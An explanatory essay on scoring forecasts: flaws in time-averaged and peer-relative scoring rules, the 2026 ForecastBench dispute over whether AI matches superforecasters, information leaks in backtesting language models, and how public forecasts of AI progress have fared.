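Skill can outweigh the advantage of a later forecast date. Kokotajlo quotes a finding that, across all four years of the IARPA tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, even though the regular forecasters could have read another 200 days of news. This fits the BIN model's estimate that most of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise and bias. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers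 and colleagues in which superforecasters at 300 days matched regular forecasters at 60. That study's comparison is of how well forecasters separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't, rather than of overall accuracy, so the two findings can both be right.

How far skill can make up for forecasting earlier depends on the subject. As Kokotajlo points out, information about the weather goes out of date within days, while information about the climate can stay current for decades. Even the most skilled forecaster could not predict rain 300 days ahead better than an ordinary person looking out of the window on the day.

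### Scores that try to make the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to compare only forecasts that two people held on the same day. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are A's and B's forecasts for question $i$ on that day, the comparison is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(a_i-y_i)^2-(b_i-y_i)^2\right].$$

Suppose A forecasts 20% on Monday. On Friday, after some public news, A moves to 60% and B makes a first forecast of 65%. The event happens. A's Monday forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, and B's Friday forecast gets 0.1225. A's Friday forecast gets 0.16, so almost all of the gap between A's Monday score and B's score came from the difference in dates.

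This method equalises dates but not access to information. It can also mislead us if A posted a forecast in March and forgot about it, because the number shown on Friday is still A's March opinion. If forecasts are public, B can copy A's number just before the deadline and tie with A.

**Time-averaged scores.** To reward people for being right early, a contest can score the forecast that a person held on each day and average over the $T$ days that the question was open:

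$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y)^2.$$

*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* scores a crowd's forecasts by averaging their daily Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose a question is open for ten days, and two people start at 20% and later move to 65%, one after three days and the other after seven. If the event happens, the first scores 0.28 and the second 0.48. We can't tell from these scores whether the first person was more diligent or had a friend who knew the answer.

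Averaging over time can also stop a score from being proper, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove for the version that Good Judgment Open used. The trouble comes from questions that close early if the event happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something happens within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and the answer is no. A forecaster says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, so they count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only two weeks out of 52. The expected score is

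$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 74\%$. An honest forecaster who says 10% expects 0.081, and one who says 74% expects 0.026. In general, if the early period has probability $q$ of producing the event and makes up a fraction $f$ of the question's full life, the best report is $q/(q+(1-q)f)$. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, that is 88%.

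Forecasters may inflate their early probabilities without intending to cheat, just because they learn from their scores that high early numbers do well. Sempere and Lawsen show a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, where the crowd's forecast started far too high and then drifted down. The remedy is to score each question through its planned closing date, counting any days after the event as days with no error. Honest forecasts then get the best expected score again.

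The flaw is also relevant to the classified-access comparison. The tournament reportedly rewarded the project's survey forecasters under a score of this kind, while traders in both markets earned points under a different rule. The project's algorithm also pushed forecasts towards the extremes, which the flawed score can reward. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 25% chance of happening each day for several days. Under the flawed score, where lower is better, exaggerated forecasts get 0.182 and honest ones get 0.193. Under the corrected score, exaggerated forecasts get 0.160 and honest ones do better with 0.154. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants had voted not to fix it.

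Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw could have given the project an advantage of 10% to 20%, too little to explain its lead of 35% to 72% over the other research teams. But that advantage would account for much of a 34.7% lead over the analysts.

**Scores relative to peers.** Some questions are harder than others, so platforms often subtract the average score of everyone who answered the same question:

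$$(p-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2.$$

Negative numbers are better than average. Suppose three peers say 10%, 20% and 60%, and you know nothing about the subject. If you copy their average, 30%, and the event happens, you score 0.49 while your peers average 0.537. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.09 and they average 0.137. Either way you beat their average score by 0.047, which is the variance of their forecasts, so you gain something by copying whenever your peers disagree. Lawsen, or possibly Sempere, thought that copying the community forecast on Metaculus could take a new user into the top 100 within months. Lawsen was himself among the site's top 50 forecasters.

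Relative scores also affect which questions people answer and what they tell each other. If a platform ranks people by their average relative score, someone who is certain that an event won't happen has little reason to say so when the crowd is already at 5%. The gain is only 0.0025, while good forecasters average about 0.05, according to Sempere and Lawsen. A dishonest forecaster can open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts, which raises the peers' average Brier score and makes the forecaster look better. Even an honest forecaster gains by keeping useful information private, and a leading Metaculus forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason.

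**Market scoring rules.** The economist Robin Hanson devised a rule that pays each person for improving on the previous forecast. In its logarithmic form, someone who moves the public probability from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$ receives

$$\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log_2\frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

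Suppose the outsider leaves the forecast at 20% and the insider, after a positive test, moves it to 65%. The insider gains 1.70 bits if the event happens and loses 1.19 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is 0.69 bits. Averaged over positive and negative tests, the expected gain is 0.27 bits, which is the test's value under the log score. Someone who copies the current forecast gains nothing. According to technicalities and colleagues, both the analysts' market and the project's own market used this rule.

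Someone who moves the forecast only once does best by reporting honestly, but someone who can move it twice may do better by bluffing. After a positive test, the insider could first lower the forecast from 20% to 5%. If another trader takes this as a sign of a negative test and lowers it further, to 3%, the insider can then raise it to 65%. The insider's expected gain is then 1.16 bits, partly at the other trader's expense, compared with 0.69 bits for one honest move. If nobody else changes the forecast between the insider's two moves, they add up to the same payment as one honest move.

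People have tried to mislead ordinary betting markets too. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the PredictIt market.

Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities under any of these rules. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 rivals. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when deliberately distorting two of them. The incentive to distort mostly disappeared once the contest had about ten questions. They suggest a lottery in which forecasters with better scores get more tickets, so that forecasters again try to maximize their expected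 score rather than their chance of coming first.

### The ForecastBench dispute

All these problems came up in 2026, when people argued about whether AI had caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 new questions to AI systems every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms and half from templates applied to data such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from prediction platforms.

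The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, so the two sides had answered different questions two years apart. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats.

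To compare forecasts from the two years, the benchmark adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For a question from a prediction platform, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due. This is a peer score with the market as the only peer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the results from the public data. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own set of questions. The 95% intervals for these margins are about 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi, far too wide to say which is better.

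The adjustment is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the AI systems had a harder benchmark to beat. The adjustment would also be unfair if one group had more of the questions on which markets are easy to beat. Dominus checked for this and found that forecasters tended to do better against the market when its price was near 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

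Published scores can also mislead when they come from different dates. ForecastBench converts a Brier score $B$ into an index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Comparing April's human score with August's AI scores would have shown a human lead that no longer existed.

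A forecaster who copies the price from an accurate market gets a good score, but anyone who already has the price learns nothing from the forecast. On market questions, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best model on the benchmark, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

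Dominus calculated that copying the displayed price would score 70.9 on the index. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher and the superforecasters 4.7 points higher, so neither was merely copying. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Of 527 system entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the due date, ten days after the price that forecasters could see. The market's Brier score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767 over those ten days, so a system that copied the older price exactly would still score worse than the market.

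Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and finds that superforecasters added far more information. The evidence on superforecasters again comes from the single round in 2024.

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports one between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems, for the first time. The institute therefore seems about right that the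 best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind, although its 2024 baseline was weak evidence for that conclusion. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

### When a test contains later information

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test language models on questions whose answers are already known and try to restrict the model to information from before a chosen date. If later information gets through, the model has information that the researchers assume it lacks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

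The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

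Search engines are another source of leaks. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to the months before it won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize. Even a page with the right date can leak information, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

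A model's training data may include events after the cutoff date its developer states. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 normally responded that it was unaware of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When researchers stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They caution that this could have been a guess, since newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit.

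A small leak can matter a lot. If the outsider in the test-result example learned the answer to one question in ten, their average Brier score would improve by 0.016, from 0.16 to 0.144. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 that Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 was only 0.02. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, gives this as a reason to distrust claims, based on past questions, that AI matches superforecasters.

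Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that could have been resolved by the time of the test, whatever the answer. They also suggest treating a model's release date, rather than its stated cutoff, as the limit of what it might know. To address copying, they would give the model past market prices openly and measure how much it improves on them. ForecastBench avoids leaks of later information by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet, but a new system must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard.

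## How public forecasts of AI progress have scored

Between 2022 and 2025, several groups, including AI researchers, superforecasters, newsletter readers and members of the public, made numerical forecasts of AI progress. We now know the answers to many of their questions. Most of the forecasters had no access to AI laboratories' unpublished results, so we can ask how much of their error came from missing information.

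### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

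| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
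| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is the level that human experts reached.

Some questions have two starting values because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, in December 2024, while the survey was open. The highest known score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. The median forecast of people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final value, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median was almost exactly right because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

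Until the announcement, anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's results was an insider with private information. The early respondents couldn't have known the result, though they could have allowed for the chance that some laboratory had a much better model it hadn't announced. Even the later respondents started from a slightly wrong number, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final answer came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

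The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and part of that error also came from the starting value. The survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

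The forecasting error on Cybench is harder to excuse. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's best guess from those explanations is that people pointed to the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating the scores. Many also expected laboratories to withhold high scores on a hacking test.

Four of the survey's questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models are in a given area. We can score three of them directly, but OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.49. Their average, 0.2575, is slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% each time,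 but three decisions by one company are very little evidence.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Over all seven numerical questions, 77% did, close to the intended 80%. However, the roughly 900 ranges were for only seven answers, so a couple more surprises like the revenue figure would have made the same people look badly overconfident.

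### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who spent four months forecasting risks to humanity, as Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

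| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these percentages are presumably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since nobody would give 25% to one exact score. Over many unrelated questions, even an excellent forecaster's percentages should average about 50%, because results should beat a good median half the time. Both groups' percentages were well below that, and the superforecasters' were much lower than the other group's.

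The experts gave 8.6% on the Olympiad question, close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Their log score is −3.54 and the superforecasters' is −5.44, a gap of 1.9 bits. The two groups' Brier scores are almost equally bad, at 0.84 and 0.95.

The experts' better forecasts on AI may not have come from knowing things the superforecasters didn't, since the tournament gave the two groups months to exchange arguments. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, there was no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts on their own subjects. On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air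 that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, and the answer was 0.01 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups also scored worse than two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute points out that many of the questions suited these methods, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend method.

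### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts and the public every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so most didn't build AI systems for a living.

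A panel like this can be scored only if everyone agrees on what each number is a probability of. The Institute had to revise its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed confusion over this in a question that asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress. The share of panellists you expect to call progress rapid isn't your probability that it will be rapid. If you are 60% sure of rapid progress and expect nearly everyone to recognise it when it comes, the two numbers will be quite different.

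The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, all groups lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
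| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

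Forecasters did not guess too low on every question. Todd's median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any. Todd made forecasts himself and chose which questions to review, and he wrote most about those with striking results.

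The review also mixes forecasts from different dates. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025, when he had corrected two mistakes, but by then he also had more evidence. LEAP will eventually make such changes easier to study. Its eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first in which panellists were asked to update an answer from the first round.

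### The median of 2054

Of all these groups, AI researchers appear to have made the worst forecast. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the latest round, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, notes that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues. Respondents estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054.

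In September 2026 OpenAI's AI settled the versions of the Navier-Stokes problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. This Millennium problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that it took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and check it. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that Anthropic has proved that VP is not equal to VNP, a result in the theory of computation.

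The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. It's tempting to treat those 28 years as a score, but a median tells us only that a forecaster thought the event as likely to happen before that year as after it. It doesn't tell us how much probability they gave to 2025 and 2026. Here are three possible forecasts from December 2024, all with a median of 2054:

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2026 | Brier score | Log score |
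|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 2054 with a standard deviation of 10 years | 0.3% | 0.99 | −8.6 |
| The same chance every year | 4.5% | 0.91 | −4.5 |
| 20% in the first two years, the rest much later | 20% | 0.64 | −2.3 |

The first and last log scores differ by more than six bits. Someone with the last of these views thought that AI might well solve such a problem soon, but that if it didn't, the obstacles were probably deep. That view is coherent, and it gets the same scores as the outsider's 20%.

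The survey did collect some of the missing information. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve choices, and the choice of curve greatly affects the score if the event happens in the first two years, where few people's answers constrain the curve. Readers would still learn more about the researchers from such a score than from the median.

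The survey's answers also depend on the question's wording. The 2024 respondents' median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are 56 years apart. A researcher whose answers can shift by decades with the wording probably doesn't have a firm probability in mind for any particular year.

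In its second round, LEAP asked for a forecast that is much easier to score, the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by given dates. Bazir's summary of the results gives the experts' median as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 2030 figure again matches the outsider's forecast. The experts disagreed a lot about 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. If the event happens by 2040, forecasts of 81% and 30% will get log scores of −0.30 and −1.74.

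Todd gave 7% by December 2027 and calls it "woefully off". The panel gave 20%, but its deadline was three years later, at the end of 2030. If the chance is the same every year from September 2025, 20% by the end of 2030 implies about 9% by the end of 2027, so Todd's view may have been quite close to the median expert's.

A Metaculus forecast shows the same difference between a median and an early probability. The 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a combined median of December 2035 but a 26.5% probability of a solution before 2030. The recent results don't settle this question yet. Its conditions are stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

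### Many questions, one trend

Nearly everyone underestimated AI on nearly every question. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because good forecasters should be too high about as often as too low only when the questions are independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one general level of ability. If the forecast errors on these benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the five provide only about as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent questions.

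The tournament's four AI questions show how much this matters. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities. The superforecasters would have given all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. Now suppose that all four depended on the same thing, whether AI in general improved fast enough. The chance of all four could then be as high as the lowest of the four numbers, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, or about 1 in 43 and 1 in 12. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should put 98% on the experts in the first case and 79% in the second. (Even this is a little harsh on both groups, because the benchmark thresholds are the scores that AI turned out to reach.)

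Even an ideal forecaster will sometimes be wrong about everything at once. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, and that his forecasts were often about halfway between the two. That was reasonable if the evidence supported both possibilities. The fast trend continued, so his forecasts were too low, but they would have been too high if progress had slowed.

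We have to judge such a forecaster by how much probability they gave to the fast trend. The AI Digest respondents did fairly well here, since 77% of their ranges contained the answer. Their medians were close or too low on most benchmarks but too high on SWE-bench. These results don't suggest that they seriously misread the evidence, except perhaps on Cybench and revenue.

Better evidence of misjudgement comes from what people did with facts anyone could look up. Todd admits to one such error, which he could have avoided without private information. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see two years of tiny gains and expect another tiny gain.

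The LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath are even harder to explain by missing information. When panellists answered in the summer of 2025, o3's results had been public for months, yet most of them expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents had known less and were forecasting over a shorter period, but their median was 40% by the end of 2025. Disappointing news in the first half of 2025 might have justified a lower forecast, but only very disappointing news would have justified pushing the date back by more than a year. The AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts and partly lucky, so their median doesn't prove what the evidence supported, but it does show that people could make a much more accurate forecast from public sources.

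Something similar happened with the Millennium problems. LEAP asked its panellists for reasons, and those who gave high probabilities cited a public hint from Google DeepMind that it was making progress on Navier-Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities either didn't mention the hint or dismissed it. A company's hint about its own work deserves some scepticism, and the result eventually came from OpenAI, but the hint was available to both groups.

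We should be careful about saying that people should simply have followed the trend, because there are always several trends and it is easy to pick the right one afterwards. After o3's jump on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% wasn't unreasonable. The actual score was 40.7%, and he now thinks he read too much into one release. The same enthusiasm would have been about right a year later.

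AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the first AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers predicted 32 milestones in 2016, and concluded six years later that they had got the overall pace "just right". Like the recent forecasts, those predictions depended on a common trend, so neither record should be treated as dozens of independent results. The recent record is fairly described as one big surprise to which many forecasters had given too little probability, and some of the evidence they neglected was public.

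### Predictions without probabilities

Todd thinks that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He writes that you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

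The two verdicts differ mainly because Todd gives credit for being nearly on time and the Ledger doesn't. Neither can calculate a proper score, because that requires probabilities and the speakers gave none. If the speakers had meant a 20% chance for all five predictions, one hit in five would be perfect calibration, with an average Brier score of 0.16. If they had meant 90%, the average would be 0.65. Without stated probabilities, they can decide afterwards how sure they were. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what the same people say.

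Successes that come to light afterwards have a similar problem. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, and he deserves some credit. But suppose that 50 well-known people each make one bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. If the predictions are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will come true, and that is the one we will hear about. To judge how much credit Schmidt deserves, we would need a list of his other predictions, including the forgotten ones.

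In May 2022, Yudkowsky mocked forecasters on Metaculus for moving their dates for general AI much earlier after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, play games and control a robot arm. He suggested they should have seen it coming. But he hadn't posted a probability distribution of his own, so nobody could work out how he would have scored. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, accused him of claiming to be a great forecaster without a record to prove it.

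Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the accusation was unfair. He thought Yudkowsky had claimed to reason better about AI than the forecasters on Metaculus, which isn't the same as claiming a better record. Kokotajlo made a similar claim about himself, while admitting that he had hardly any record and that most of the questions about general AI wouldn't have answers for years. He also thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied".

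Gato wasn't such an obvious case of people ignoring the evidence, either. David Johnston, a Metaculus forecaster, explained that he had doubted anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, as the question required. His forecast had been 2034, when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after Gato. He had learned that a laboratory had chosen to build such a system, which people at DeepMind knew before he did.

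Others in the discussion tried to judge Yudkowsky by his debate years earlier with Robin Hanson about whether a small group might suddenly build an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to learn from CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models have clearly refuted that. But Davis also warned that asking whose worldview seems "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record, because explaining away a surprise is nearly as easy as inventing the worldview was.

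Christiano, assessing the same debate, thought Yudkowsky had been right and Hanson badly wrong about how far AI would come. But he thought Yudkowsky looked worse on whether a handful of people could make that progress, since AI projects already cost billions and were getting bigger. Oliver Habryka disagreed and expected teams of about ten to keep advancing the frontier. Christiano found this kind of argument unproductive unless people predicted something specific, and Habryka agreed to look for suitable questions.

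Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted that this was evidence against him, but said he had also expected very large teams to keep contributing. He had never given a probability that the next leading model would come from a small team, so nobody could calculate how badly his forecast had scored.

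## Grading AI timelines before the date arrives

Nobody can yet give a final score to a forecast of when AI will outdo the best human researchers, because nobody knows the date. But if the forecast spreads its probability over many years, scoring can start as soon as the first of those years has passed.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

At the start of 2025, two people forecast the year in which AI will first be able to do a certain job:

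| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 5% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% |

Until the event happens, each person's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to all the dates still to come, including never. If 2025 passes without it, A leads by log₂(0.98/0.95), or 0.04 bits. After a quiet 2026 the lead is 0.25 bits, and after a quiet 2027 it is

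$$\log_2\frac{0.90}{0.60} \approx 0.58 \text{ bits}.$$

These are running totals, so we shouldn't add them together. B gave a 40% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2027, and A gave 10%, so if it happens by then, B beats A by log₂(0.40/0.10) = 2 bits. An observer who trusted the two equally at the start should then give B 80% of the weight. If it doesn't happen by then, the observer should give A 60%.

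Before the event happens, whoever gave the most probability to later dates always has the best score. Someone who said "never" has a perfect score until the event happens, then a score of minus infinity. A ranking of AI timelines made before the event would therefore just list people from the latest forecast to the earliest.

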